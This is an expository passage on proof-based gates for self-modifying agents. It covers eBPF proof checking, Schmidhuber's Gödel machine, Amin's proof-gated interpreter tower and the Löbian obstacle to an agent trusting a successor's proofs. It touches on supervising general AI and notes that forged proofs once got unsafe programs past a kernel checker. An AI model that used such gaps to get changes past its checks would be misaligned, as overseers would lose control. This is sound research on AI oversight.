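Linux now provides a larger example. Users can load small programs into its kernel through a system called eBPF, after a built-in verifier has analyzed them. The verifier always gives an answer, but it rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes two records back to back into 800 bytes. If the first record takes up n bytes, the program allows the second at most 800 − n, so together they always fit. But the verifier tracks the two numbers separately, each as a value between 0 and 800. It therefore calculates that the second record might end at byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

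Two recent projects let the user supply a proof when this happens. The verifier writes a formula stating that the program reaches the doubtful instruction and breaks the safety rule there. The user's computer looks for a proof that the formula is contradictory, and the kernel checks it. In the 800-byte example, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. The two projects used such proofs to get the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs that it had previously rejected. Most programs still need no proof because the built-in analysis is enough.

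The reliability of this arrangement depends on the checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in an earlier project's checker, which was about 5,000 lines of C. Some of its rules were mathematically wrong, and at some steps it accepted the user's conclusion without checking anything. The team forged proofs that made the kernel accept unsafe programs. A gate with a sound theory can therefore still fail if its code does not do what the argument for its reliability assumes.

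Cai and colleagues replaced the checker with one that they verified in Lean. They proved that it accepts a proof only if the formula really is contradictory, and that its running time grows at most in proportion to the size of the input. Without the second guarantee, a hostile user might stall the kernel with a proof that takes years to check. The new checker rejects the forged proofs, accepts all the genuine ones that the old checker accepted in their tests, and is 1.3 times as fast overall. The team still has to trust the part of the verifier that writes the formula, the C compiler, and their own formal description of how C behaves. This requires much less trust than relying on whoever wrote the program, but a mistake in any of the three could let a bad program in.

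### The Gödel machine

In proof-carrying code, the gate stays the same. The *Gödel machine*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, applies the same requirement to an agent that may rewrite all of its own software, including the part that checks proofs. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) gives the details.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in its environment, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the environment, the resources that computation uses, and the goal, expressed as a utility function. The search program produces pairs of a proposed rewrite and a proof. Only six instructions can alter a proof. They allow operations such as adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference, recording an observation of the machine's own state or deleting a line, but none can insert an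 arbitrary sentence, so the proof is valid at every stage and the machine only has to check its last line.

The Gödel machine rewrites its software only if it finds what Schmidhuber calls a *target theorem* while there is still enough time to act on it. This theorem states that carrying out the rewrite at a certain time yields more utility than leaving the software as it is. Leaving the software as it is includes continuing to search, so the theorem also compares the rewrite with whatever the machine might find later. Because utility covers the machine's whole future, the proof must take into account every later rewrite that the new software might make.

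Schmidhuber's main theorem is that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that it is better than waiting for an alternative. Consistency is too weak an assumption. Consistent axioms can be false, like the earlier theory that wrongly proved that a program would earn the 20 dollars, and a false target theorem can follow from them. The machine would then make a harmful rewrite even though its proof was valid. The theorem requires the axioms to be sound, at least for target theorems. This is demanding for a Gödel machine because many of its axioms are about the physical world, and a description of a robot's motor, for example, can be wrong without being contradictory.

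Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, and argues that this should not worry anyone because humans cannot do much about such cases either. But people adopt software without a proof all the time, usually because it did well in tests, and much of it is an improvement. They gain by accepting a risk that the Gödel machine does not take. Schmidhuber's better answer is that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. Even then, the machine may lack the time or memory to find a proof that exists.

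Fallenstein and Soares treat the Gödel machine as a special case of their own agent, in which the default action is to continue as an agent of the same kind. They show that a Gödel machine runs into the Löbian obstacle when it tries to become another Gödel machine with the same theory.

### Reflective programs that carry proofs

No one has built a full Gödel machine, but Amin (2026) reports a small self-modifying system whose changes must carry proofs. The
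 paper, *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, was an invited paper at the conference Logic in Computer Science (LICS). A *reflective* program can inspect and change itself while it runs. Programmers have built such systems since the 1980s, but proving anything about them was very hard because any part of the program might change the meaning of the rest. In 1998, the computer scientist Mitchell Wand showed that in one such setting, replacing one piece of code with another is never safe unless the two differ only in the names of their variables.

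Amin's system is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that carry out the instructions of other programs. Each interpreter runs on the one above it, and a program can change the rules of its own interpreter, one level up. A gate between the levels admits a change only with a proof, checked by Lean, that the change is a *conservative extension*, meaning that every operation that worked before still gives the same result. A person, a language model or a search program may propose the change, since the gate does not rely on the proposer.

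Two changes illustrate the policy. In the tower's notation, (+ 1 2) means "apply addition to 1 and 2" and gives 3. Under the original rules, (2 3 4) gives no result, because 2 is a number, not an operation. The first change makes a number in this position multiply whatever follows it, so (2 3 4) gives 24. This change leaves (+ 1 2) at 3, and the gate admits it. The second change doubles every numerical result. It would turn (+ 1 2) into 6, so no proof exists that it is conservative, and the gate rejects it.

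Amin also published a shorter version of the tower, about 3,600 lines of Lean, in the GitHub repository *namin/lean-emerald*. One theorem there shows that if the tower starts as a conservative extension of the original and changes only through the gate, it remains one after any number of changes. A second shows that if a program running on the tower does not modify it and gives a value under the original rules, the program gives the same value after any admitted changes. This is the guarantee one would want when a parent approves a long series of rewrites, though it covers only a very simple system and a modest specification.

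The specification protects only what already worked. A change that made (2 3 4) evaluate to 7 would also be conservative, since the expression had no value before. The gate can also refuse changes that are sound. In this version of the code, it compares each proposed change with a list of changes for which Lean has checked a proof. When namin runs it with an empty list, it refuses the multiplication rule as well, although nothing is wrong with that rule.

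The gate's policy can change too, but only through the gate one level up. A related program, *climber*, applies the same approach to axioms. It starts with a very small logical theory and admits a new axiom schema only with a Lean proof that every instance is true. One schema it admits is the soundness schema for the small theory, "if φ is provable, then φ". The enlarged theory proves that the small one is consistent, which the small theory cannot do. This is a modest result, because the small theory has no axioms about provability. Lean's logic is also much stronger than the small theory, and anyone who accepts the enlarged theory on the basis of the Lean proof has to trust Lean.

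### What the gate takes for granted

Every design in this section depends on trusting that what T proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares state this condition explicitly for their agent: people who believe that the theorems of T are true can also believe that the agent does at least as well as its default action. The gate can establish that T proves a program good, but it does not test whether T proves only truths. Adding more checks of the same kind would not help, because a proof from a false axiom passes all of them.

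## Why an agent cannot trust its successor's proofs in general

For most candidates, a parent with a proof-carrying gate never has to prove that the theorems of T are true. But if the candidate is itself a program that acts on proofs, the parent has to prove in T that certain theorems of T are true in order to prove the candidate good. Löb's theorem severely limits when the parent can do this.

### The parent's argument, line by line

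The proof-checking successor in the register example writes a suggested pair only if the accompanying text is a proof in T that the pair is safe. Let b be any pair, and let S(b) be the sentence "b is safe". The parent has the successor's complete code and also reasons in T. It tries to prove that the successor never incurs the penalty, whatever suggestions arrive. The natural argument has five lines.

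| Line | Ground | Can the parent prove it in T? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the successor writes b, its checker has accepted some text as a proof of S(b). | Reading the successor's code | Yes |
| 2. If the checker accepts a text as a proof of S(b), the text really is a proof of S(b) in T, so □S(b). | Reading the checker's code | Yes |
| 3. If □S(b), then S(b). | Trust in proofs | Not for every b |
| 4. So if the successor writes b, then b is safe. | Lines 1 to 3 | Only with line 3 |
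| 5. A successor that writes a safe pair or nothing never incurs the penalty. | The rules of the example | Yes |

The parent proves the first two lines by inspecting the successor's code. This works because the successor is short, its checker always halts, and the parent can follow every branch. The third line is an instance of the soundness schema for T and makes no claim about the successor. The parent would need this instance even if it had written the checker itself and proved the checker free of bugs.

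A parent usually builds a successor because the parent does not yet know which action is right, so it needs the third line for every pair that might come up, not just for one pair it can check by arithmetic.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give the argument for any action b and any goal G. The parent reads the successor's code and proves that if the successor does b, then □(b → G), meaning the successor has a proof that b achieves the goal. To conclude b → G, the parent also needs □(b → G) → (b → G), and it needs this without knowing which action b is.

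### Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, any theory T with enough arithmetic that proves □φ → φ also proves φ. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024), Löb was answering the logician Leon Henkin's question about sentences that are equivalent to their own provability. If H is such a sentence, T proves □H → H, so by the theorem T also proves H.

The proof uses three facts about provability, known as the *derivability conditions*.

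- *Necessitation*: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ. Given an actual proof of φ, T can confirm by arithmetic that it is one.
- *Distribution*: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Writing a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ one after the other, and adding one line, gives a proof of ψ.
- *Introspection*: T proves □φ → □□φ. The reasoning that justifies necessitation is simple enough for T to carry out itself.

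The proof also uses a self-referential sentence. For any φ, Gödel's coding yields a sentence ψ such that T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Kleene's recursion theorem is the analogous result for programs. If φ is "5 and 5 is safe", then ψ amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then 5 and 5 is safe". If T proves □φ → φ, then each of the following lines is a theorem of T.

| Line | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. ψ → (□ψ → φ) | One half of the equivalence for ψ |
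| 2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | Necessitation |
| 3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Distribution |
| 4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Distribution again |
| 5. □ψ → □□ψ | Introspection |
| 6. □ψ → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7. □φ → φ | The assumption |
| 8. □ψ → φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9. ψ | Line 8 and the other half of the equivalence |
| 10. □ψ | Necessitation |
| 11. φ | Lines 8 and 10 |

The proof does not depend on what φ is about or whether it is true. The first six lines hold in T without the assumption, and show only that if T proves ψ, it also proves φ. With the assumption, T proves ψ, and then φ. Ahrenbach gives a twelve-step version entirely inside the □ operator, which shows that T itself proves □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Ahrenbach also counts the existence of the self-referential sentence as a fourth condition, since a logic that is not about arithmetic may not have one.

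T can therefore prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it can already prove φ. In the register example, the parent can prove the third line of its argument for the pairs (2, 6) and (6, 2). If T is consistent, the parent cannot prove that line for any other pair.

### Consistency as a special case

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is the contradiction 0 = 1. Because T refutes 0 = 1, the implication □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to ¬□(0 = 1), which states that T is consistent. If T proves this sentence, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1. So no consistent T of this kind proves its own consistency.

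This special case settles the register example. If T were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that 5 and 5 is safe, and someone could make the successor write that bad pair by sending it the proof. Conversely, if the successor ever wrote a bad pair, T would prove both that the pair is safe and, by arithmetic, that it is not. Both arguments are simple enough to carry out in T, so T proves that "This successor is good, whatever it receives" is equivalent to "T is consistent". If T is consistent, then the successor is good, but no argument the parent could make in T would prove it.

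In this small example, the parent can instead put the successor inside the filter described earlier. The filter tests the pair directly before writing it, so its safety does not depend on T's proofs. This does not help when the only way to tell whether an action achieves the goal is to reason about its consequences.

For goals of that kind, Löb's theorem implies that if the parent could prove □(b → G) → (b → G) for all actions b at once, it could also prove b → G for all of them. The parent could therefore trust the successor's proofs about which actions work only if it could also prove that every action works, in which case it would not need a successor to choose.

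The problem remains if the successor has stronger axioms. LaVictoire imagines an AI called Deep Thought 1.0 that considers building Deep Thought 2.0, which has greater powers of deduction. The first machine cannot predict what the second will do, but it seems enough to know that the second has the same goals, acts only on what it deduces, and deduces reliably. The first machine cannot prove the last of these if its own theory is consistent. Every proof in the weaker theory is also a proof in the stronger one, so if the weaker theory proved that the stronger proves only truths, it would prove the same about itself. Löb's theorem rules this out for any consistent theory. The obstacle need not apply to theories weaker than the parent's own, and some of the repairs discussed later depend on such theories.

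### A proof in hand and proofs not yet seen

The parent can still use proofs that other agents find. When it checks such a proof line by line, it derives the conclusion φ from its own axioms, so it never has to infer φ from □φ. The parent can also approve a successor if it can work out the successor's every move beforehand, since it can then check the proof behind each move.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it, using the same axioms. The assistant reports that it has proved A, the sentence that would permit the machine to act. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in T, so it knows □A, but it still cannot infer A. It has to get the proof and check it, although it already knows that the check will succeed. The proof might be too long for the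 machine to check, even though a short argument shows that it exists.

Weaver notes an easy fix for a single sentence A, which is to let the machine act on □A whenever it may act on A. This changes the rule for acting but not the theory T. If T is sound, this is harmless, because whenever T proves □A, a proof of A exists.

The parent's problem with its successor is harder because the parent proves only that □S(b) holds if the successor writes b, not □S(b) itself for any particular b. To conclude that b is safe if the successor writes it, the parent has to pass from □S(b) to S(b) while both are still suppositions. A rule that applies only to established facts does not permit this step, and T lacks the implication □S(b) → S(b) that would. Similarly, when the machine can prove "A, or else □A", either alternative should be enough, but the machine does not know which one holds, so it cannot conclude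 A.

Another of Weaver's examples shows how wide the gap is. Let A(n) be the sentence "text number n is not a proof of 0 = 1 in T". If text n is not such a proof, T can prove this by a finite check. If it is one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). T can carry out this argument, so it proves that for every n, A(n) has a proof in T. If T could then infer that A(n) holds for every n, it would prove its own consistency. So the parent can prove in T that, for every text, T has a proof that the text is safe, but it cannot prove in T that all the texts are safe.

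If an assistant only reports proofs, the parent has time to check each one. But a successor that acts for itself writes to the registers before the parent has seen the proof, and after a self-modification the parent may no longer exist to check it. Weaver therefore treats delegation as harder than getting permission for one action. The parent has to affirm beforehand every judgement that the successor might make.

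### An agent that improves on a default

Fallenstein and Soares find the obstacle in their suggester-verifier agent, which takes a suggested action only if it has a proof that the action's expected utility is at least that of a default action. Suppose the suggested action would rewrite the agent as a successor of the same design, with a new suggester, a new default for each observation, and a theory T′ in which it checks proofs. The agent needs a proof in its own theory T that this rewrite is at least as good as its current default.

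The argument rests on two assumptions about the environment. First, the expected utility of the rewrite is the utility of what the successor does after its next observation, averaged over everything it might observe. (A separate term covers the possibility that something outside disrupts the successor's workings.) Second, if the successor took its own default every time, the result would be at least as good as the present default. The agent then has to prove only that the successor's actual choices are never worse than the successor's defaults.

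The argument for this has two parts, which correspond closely to the two kinds of step in the register example. The first part, equation (6) in Fallenstein and Soares, follows from the successor's source code. Whatever the successor observes, either T′ proves that the successor's action is at least as good as its default, or that action is the default. The agent can prove this in T by inspecting the program. The second part, assumption (4), is only about the theories. It requires T to prove, for every property φ that its language can express, that any number n has the property if T′ proves that it does. Actions and observations can be coded as numbers, so this covers the successor's proofs about them.

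The conclusion follows from the two parts together. If T′ proves that the action is at least as good as the default, then by assumption (4) it is, and if the action is the default, the claim is trivial. But if T and T′ are both ZFC, and ZFC is consistent, assumption (4) fails. Equation (6) still holds, but the agent cannot finish the proof even with complete knowledge of the source code. It lacks a reason to believe proofs *about* expected utility, so its uncertainty about the world makes no difference here.

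Fallenstein and Soares extend the argument to the Gödel machine, which meets the obstacle on both sides of the comparison it has to make. Suppose it considers rewriting itself as another Gödel machine with the same theory. To show that the new machine will choose well, it would have to show that the new machine's proofs can be trusted, but it cannot even prove that their shared theory is consistent.

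Leaving the software as it is also causes trouble, because the target theorem has to show that a rewrite is strictly better than continuing to run the current Gödel machine. If the theory were inconsistent, that machine might find a proof that exploits the contradiction and happens to recommend the best policy of all. This would be a very odd way to get good results, but a strict proof has to rule it out. The machine cannot do so, and therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

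These arguments show that the natural proof fails for Gödel machines, but a particular machine might still be able to prove enough about its own search to justify some rewrites. Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the difficulty by itself. LaVictoire points out in the discussion of the notes that Löb's theorem has a version for bounded proof searches, which behaves the same way once the bounds are large enough.

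### Adding the trust as an axiom

Adding the soundness schema for a theory T to T's axioms produces a stronger theory, but the new axioms only cover proofs in the original T. If a successor uses the stronger theory, the agent again needs a reason to trust its proofs. This is true even for PA and ZFC, whose soundness schemas most mathematicians would accept.

If ZFC is extended with a schema that covers all of the new theory's own proofs, including those that use the schema, the new theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares explain that self-reference makes it possible to define such a theory, which satisfies assumption (4) with T and T′ the same. But the theory has □φ → φ as a theorem for every φ, so by Löb's theorem it proves every φ.

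In the register example, the consequence is a loss of 1,000 dollars. If φ is "5 and 5 is safe", line 7 of the proof of Löb's theorem is now an axiom, and the eleven lines, written out in full, form a valid proof that 5 and 5 is safe. Anyone can send this proof to the successor, and its checker will accept it. In the model of Fallenstein and Soares, the theory proves that no possible action is worse than the default.

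A reader of LaVictoire's announcement suggested a seemingly more modest rule, under which the agent would act on whatever it could prove *assuming* that its deductions are reliable, without claiming that they are. The reply was that this is also inconsistent if those deductions include ones that use the assumption, because the system would then prove its own consistency. Another reader observed that the agent could keep the assumption out of its theory and act when it can prove "if my theory is consistent, this action is good". This avoids the contradiction, but the reader added that it still does not let the agent move to a stronger theory.

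Fallenstein and Soares also describe the problem without formal logic. An agent wants a certain button to be pressed and does not care when. At each step, it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases, so there is no harm in doing nothing now. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*.

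The formal version uses the suggester-verifier agent. Pressing the button is the default and has utility 1, while doing nothing has the utility of whatever the agent does next. By inspecting its own code, the agent proves that its next action will either be the default or come with a proof that its utility is at least 1. If the agent can use assumption (4) for its own theory, it can conclude that the utility is at least 1 in both cases. It has then proved that doing nothing is at least as good as pressing the button, so it accepts doing nothing. Each version of the agent relies on the next one's reasoning in this way, so none of them ever presses the button.

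If the theory is ZFC, the agent lacks assumption (4), so it cannot use this argument to justify waiting and presses the button by default. The Löbian obstacle is thus useful here, and Fallenstein and Soares warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. They also think the problem goes beyond formal proof, because an earlier attempt to avoid the obstacle with probabilities led to almost the same paradox.

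The button argument requires a goal without a deadline. If the button must be pressed within a hundred steps, the agent cannot leave the task to a later version at the hundredth step. Postponement is also harmless when the specification only forbids something, as the penalty specification does, because an agent that puts off writing forever never writes a bad pair. But the theory is still inconsistent in these cases, and because it proves everything, it will eventually justify an action worse than delay.

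### Does an agent that acts on proofs already trust them?

The obstacle can look artificial, because the parent acts on its own proofs without first proving that they are reliable, yet refuses to rely on the same kind of proof when a successor finds it. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, develops this objection.

The author compares the parent's position to David Hume's problem of induction. No one can justify their own way of reasoning from first principles, yet people still reason and expect their conclusions to hold. An agent that acts on its proofs must therefore already believe that its logic is sound. The author locates this belief outside the logic, in the link between formal sentences and what they describe. A chess program that has never been told about castling might reason perfectly from the rules it has and still be wrong about the game, and no further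 reasoning from those rules would reveal the mistake. The author argues that an agent that believes its logic is sound will accept a proof in that logic from any source, and can leave proving things to others. The author agrees that the agent cannot add an axiom that its logic, including that axiom, is sound, because by Löb's theorem the resulting logic would be inconsistent.

A commenter replied that the agent now has a stronger system, consisting of the original logic L and the belief that L is sound. The agent cannot use this system to prove that the system itself is sound. It can therefore trust others who use only L, but not others who also believe that L is sound, and so it cannot trust itself. The author answered that the subordinate doesn't need this belief, since it only has to produce valid proofs in L. This works for one delegation, but it requires the approving agent to assume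 more than its subordinate does, and the subordinate could not approve a copy of itself in the same way.

The commenter also kept asking what the proposed agent would do differently. The author answered that its reasoning does not change, but the objection fails for that reason. An agent acts on a proof of S(b) when it has the proof. To approve a successor beforehand, a proof-based parent needs the premise "if □S(b), then S(b)", which a habit of acting on proofs does not supply. If the parent's reasoning has not changed, the third line of its argument is still missing, so its gate still rejects the successor.

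Ahrenbach's work suggests why it would be risky to turn the habit into a belief that the agent can reason with. Standard logics of knowledge and belief also use a box, meaning "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". S5, the most common logic of knowledge, satisfies all three derivability conditions and has an axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. If the logic also contains self-referential sentences like ψ, Löb's argument shows that the agent knows every sentence, including false ones. The usual logic of belief, KD45, fails in a similar way because its agents believe that their own beliefs are consistent.

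Defenders of these logics can reply that the logics contain no sentences like ψ. Ahrenbach objects that people can think about such sentences, and that many of these logics already include common knowledge, whose definition refers to itself. The first objection is good for agents that can do arithmetic. The second is weaker, because S5 remains consistent with common knowledge added, so that kind of self-reference does not supply ψ. An agent that reasons about its own code, however, can form ψ, and would have to keep any general belief in its own soundness out of its reasoning. It then could not use that belief to prove that its successor is good.

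The post is still right that people who believe T is sound have good reason to want the parent to approve the proof-checking successor. They could give the parent a new rule, for instance that it may approve any successor that acts only on proofs in T. This changes the agent's design, as the commenter wanted. The rule would need careful wording, because if it also let the parent approve successors that follow the same rule, a series of agents could each build the next without any of them pressing the button. The commenter later conceded having been too stubborn about a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable, and noted that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had claimed only that Löb's theorem *seems* to present an obstacle.

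In the same discussion, the author distinguished trusting another agent's proofs from trusting that the agent will do what it has promised. The commenter replied that a parent deciding whether to delegate needs both. In the register example, the parent learns how the successor will behave by reading its code, and lacks only trust in its proofs. If the successor were too complicated to analyze, the parent might be unable to show even that the successor acts only on valid proofs. Because that is the first line of the parent's argument, a proof that T is sound would not help.

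## How the two limits are related and where one holds without the other

There is an exact link between undecidability and the Löbian obstacle, but a parent can meet either limit without the other. Both limits come from self-reference. The candidate in Moser and colleagues' theorem computes the gate's verdict on its own code and then does the opposite, and the sentence ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem refers to its own provability. This similarity makes it easy to treat the two limits as one, as Gumbau Mezquita does in describing a single obstruction that reappears whenever someone tries to escape it.

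### A program that looks for a contradiction

Let c be a program that goes through all finite texts in order, checks whether each is a proof of 0 = 1 in T, and halts if it finds one. T is consistent exactly when c never halts, so the consistency of T can be stated as a claim about one short program.

Another successor runs c and, if c halts, writes 5 and 5. This successor and the proof-checking successor are each good exactly when T is consistent. T proves both equivalences, so if it can prove either successor good, it can prove the other good.

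Undecidability implies that a sound T cannot prove every true statement that a program runs forever, but the earlier argument, which compared two lists of programs, does not show which ones T cannot prove. Gödel's second theorem gives a specific example, since it shows that T cannot prove that c runs forever.

A theorem of Friedman, Goldfarb and Harrington links halting to provability more generally. *Turing jumps through provability* (Joosten 2015) gives a short proof. For every program e there is a sentence ρ such that, if T is consistent, e halts exactly when T proves ρ. The sentence ρ is the self-referential claim that e halts and that no proof of ρ comes earlier than the record of e's run in the list of all texts.

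Suppose e halts. If a proof of ρ comes before the record of e halting, then T proves ρ. If none does, then ρ is true, and T can prove it by a finite check. Now suppose that T proves ρ but e never halts. Then T can also prove that a proof of ρ comes before any record of e halting, so T refutes ρ too and is inconsistent.

For a computer, finding out what T proves is therefore exactly as hard as finding out which programs halt. This does not make the two limits the same, because the Löbian obstacle concerns what T can prove about its own proofs.

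### What Gödel's second theorem needs in addition

The program r from the earlier example searches for a proof in T that r itself is good, and writes 5 and 5 if it finds one. If T is consistent, r is good but T cannot prove it. People can establish this by reasoning about T from outside, knowing only that T is consistent, that a machine can check T's proofs, and that T can reproduce any finite run of a program.

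Deriving Gödel's second theorem from r requires carrying out this reasoning in T. Suppose in T that r writes the bad pair. Then r has found a proof that r is good. Since r's run was finite, T also has a proof that r wrote the pair, and so that r is not good. Together, the two proofs yield a proof of 0 = 1. So T proves that if T is consistent, then r is good. If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove that r is good, and r would find that proof and write 5 and 5.

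This argument uses two of the derivability conditions. Joining the two proofs requires distribution. The other condition, introspection, is a special case of the claim that T can prove whatever a finite run shows, because □φ states that a certain search halts. Undecidability alone does not establish either condition, because it does not show that T can prove these facts about its own proofs.

Solomon Feferman showed in 1960 that PA can prove a sentence expressing its own consistency if the sentence defines PA's axioms in an unusual way, as Pakhomov (2019) recounts in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*. One such definition counts x as an axiom if x is an axiom of PA in the ordinary sense and no contradiction follows from the axioms of PA up to and including x. Because PA is consistent, this picks out exactly the usual axioms. But PA can easily prove that the axioms, so defined,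 are consistent, because any proof of a contradiction would use finitely many axioms, and the last of these counts as an axiom only if no contradiction follows from the axioms up to that point.

This does not help a parent that reasons in PA. The successor's checker recognizes axioms in the ordinary way, by their form, so what the parent learns from its code is about provability in the ordinary sense. PA cannot prove that the two definitions pick out the same axioms, because it would then prove its own consistency in the ordinary sense too.

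### The limits side by side

The table compares the two limits under the specification that only forbids the penalty.

| | Undecidability | Löbian obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| What the parent has to judge | Every program that anyone might propose | One program, whose code it knows completely |
| What is missing | A total procedure that is always right | A proof in T that this program is good |
| What the argument assumes | The gate is itself a program | The parent acts on proofs in T, and T satisfies the derivability conditions |
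| Can an outside observer see the answer? | Often for one program, but no observer who follows a fixed program can do so for all | Yes, given a reason to believe that T is consistent |
| Does a stronger theory help? | It settles more programs but never all of them | It can settle this successor, but not one that uses the stronger theory |

The last two rows explain why the Löbian obstacle can seem unreal to an outside observer. Most mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove, and they can use this premise to see that a successor that acts on proofs in PA is good. With undecidability, no single added premise of this kind would let the parent's gate decide every case.

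### An exact copy of the parent

Suppose the parent is the proof-checking program and the candidate successor is an exact copy of it, to be run on a second computer with two registers of its own. A gate can recognize copies by comparing the programs' texts character by character. This comparison always halts and correctly determines whether the candidate is a copy. Rice's theorem does not apply, because being a copy is a property of the program's text.

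From the comparison, the parent can prove that the copy will respond to every suggestion exactly as the parent would, so the copy is good if the parent's program is good. But T can prove that the parent's program is good only if T can prove its own consistency, which a consistent T cannot do. The parent therefore cannot approve the copy by proof. The Löbian obstacle remains even though the code is familiar and there is no infinite family of candidates.

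A designer could add a rule that lets the parent accept exact copies of itself. If the parent's program is good, the rule never admits a bad program. The parent still cannot prove that the rule is reliable, so the designer has to justify it from outside T.

### A successor with weaker axioms

A parent that reasons in ZFC will approve a successor that accepts only proofs in PA. ZFC proves that the whole numbers form a set, and it can define what it means for a sentence of arithmetic to be true of that set. It also proves that the axioms of PA are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth, so by induction on the length of proofs, every theorem of PA is true. The parent can therefore prove the third line of its argument, "if PA proves that b is safe, then b is safe", for all pairs at once. It gets the other lines by reading the code, as before.

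The Löbian obstacle is absent here, but undecidability is not, since the same parent still has no total gate that judges every program correctly.

The parent's theory does not have to be stronger than the successor's in every respect. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA from a theory that has very little ordinary induction but adds a form of induction along an ordering much longer than that of the whole numbers. Each theory proves things that the other does not, so neither is stronger. A parent that reasons in Gentzen's theory could approve the PA successor under the penalty specification, where consistency is enough.

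However, two different consistent theories of this kind cannot prove each other's consistency. Suppose T proves that U is consistent and U proves that T is consistent. T can then prove that if T were inconsistent, U would prove this by checking the proof of a contradiction. T can also prove that U proves T consistent, so U would be inconsistent too. But T proves that U is consistent, so T proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem T is inconsistent. Two agents therefore cannot avoid the obstacle by adopting different axioms and proving each other's consistency.

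Gumbau Mezquita argues that supervision cannot help either, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, so the same undecidability returns at every level. This is a good objection to a supervisor that is supposed to judge all possible programs, but it does not apply to one that has to approve a single given program, as the ZFC parent does. The parent would still find it hard to establish its own consistency, but the undecidability of halting is not the reason.

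### Code with no prover inside

Some successors simulate a program e on an input w and write 5 and 5 if the simulation ends. In most of them, e has nothing to do with logic. It might sort a list or look for an odd perfect number. No total gate judges every successor of this kind correctly, but the Löbian obstacle does not arise, because these successors do not act on proofs.

If e looks for an odd perfect number, the parent may lack a proof, as in the Goldbach case. But Löb's theorem gives no reason to think that the question is undecidable in T, and someone may yet find a proof. With the proof-checking successor, by contrast, the parent can know that a search of T for a proof will fail, provided that T is consistent.

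The distinction is not always visible in the code. A theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970 implies that some polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers exactly when PA is inconsistent. A program could try one set of whole numbers after another and write 5 and 5 if it finds a solution. It would contain only additions, multiplications and comparisons, but PA could not prove it good. Removing every proof checker from a successor would therefore not remove every question equivalent to the consistency of the parent's theory.

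### A parent with a halting oracle

Suppose the parent has a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts on a given input. No program can do this, but logicians use such devices to compare how hard problems are. With the oracle, the parent can judge every ordinary candidate under the penalty specification. To do so, it writes a program that tries every possible series of suggestions on the candidate and halts if the candidate ever writes a bad pair. It then asks the oracle whether that program halts.

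This gate is total, reliable and exhaustive for ordinary programs. It can also determine whether T is consistent by checking whether c halts, and so can approve the successor that checks ordinary proofs in T. The oracle removes both limits for successors that have no oracle.

Both limits return when the successor has the same oracle as the parent. A candidate with that oracle can run the parent's gate on itself and then do the opposite, as in Moser and colleagues' theorem. The halting oracle answers questions about programs without an oracle, so it cannot settle every question about programs that use it.

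For the Löbian obstacle, we first need a kind of proof that can use the oracle. Such a proof may take as an axiom any true sentence stating that a certain program never halts. A checker with the oracle can test these axioms, so the successor can still check a whole proof line by line. Logicians write [1]φ for the claim that φ has a proof of this kind. *Münchhausen provability* (Joosten, 2019) describes the usual general version, in which [n]φ means that φ has a proof from T together with all true Πₙ sentences. Ordinary provability is the case n = 0, and for n = 1 the added sentences are in effect the true statements that programs never halt.

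In his 2015 paper, Joosten notes that provability at each level obeys GL, the standard logic of provability. (His definition adds slightly different axioms, but they yield the same theorems.) GL includes Löb's theorem as the axiom □(□φ → φ) → □φ, so the theorem also holds with [1] in place of □. Therefore, a parent with a consistent theory that includes the oracle's answers cannot prove that everything a successor proves with the same oracle is true.

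Löb's theorem still holds when an ordinary machine cannot check the proofs, because its proof uses only the three derivability conditions and a self-referential sentence. *Incompleteness and Jump Hierarchies* (2019) points out that the modal form of the theorem corresponds to a principle of induction. If □φ means that φ holds in every world reachable from the current one, Löb's axiom describes structures in which no path from world to world goes on forever, a condition that does not involve computers.

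The logic *GLP*, which Giorgi Japaridze introduced, describes all the levels together. It has the axioms of GL for each level and two more that connect them:

- [n]φ → [n + 1]φ. Whatever has a proof at one level has a proof at the next.
- ⟨n⟩φ → [n + 1]⟨n⟩φ. Here ⟨n⟩φ means that φ is consistent with what is provable at level n, and the axiom states that the next level can prove this.

The second of these describes how the parent with an oracle approves an ordinary successor. If T is consistent, "c never halts" is a true statement of the permitted kind, so the parent can use it as an axiom. Each level can prove the consistency of the level below it, but not its own.

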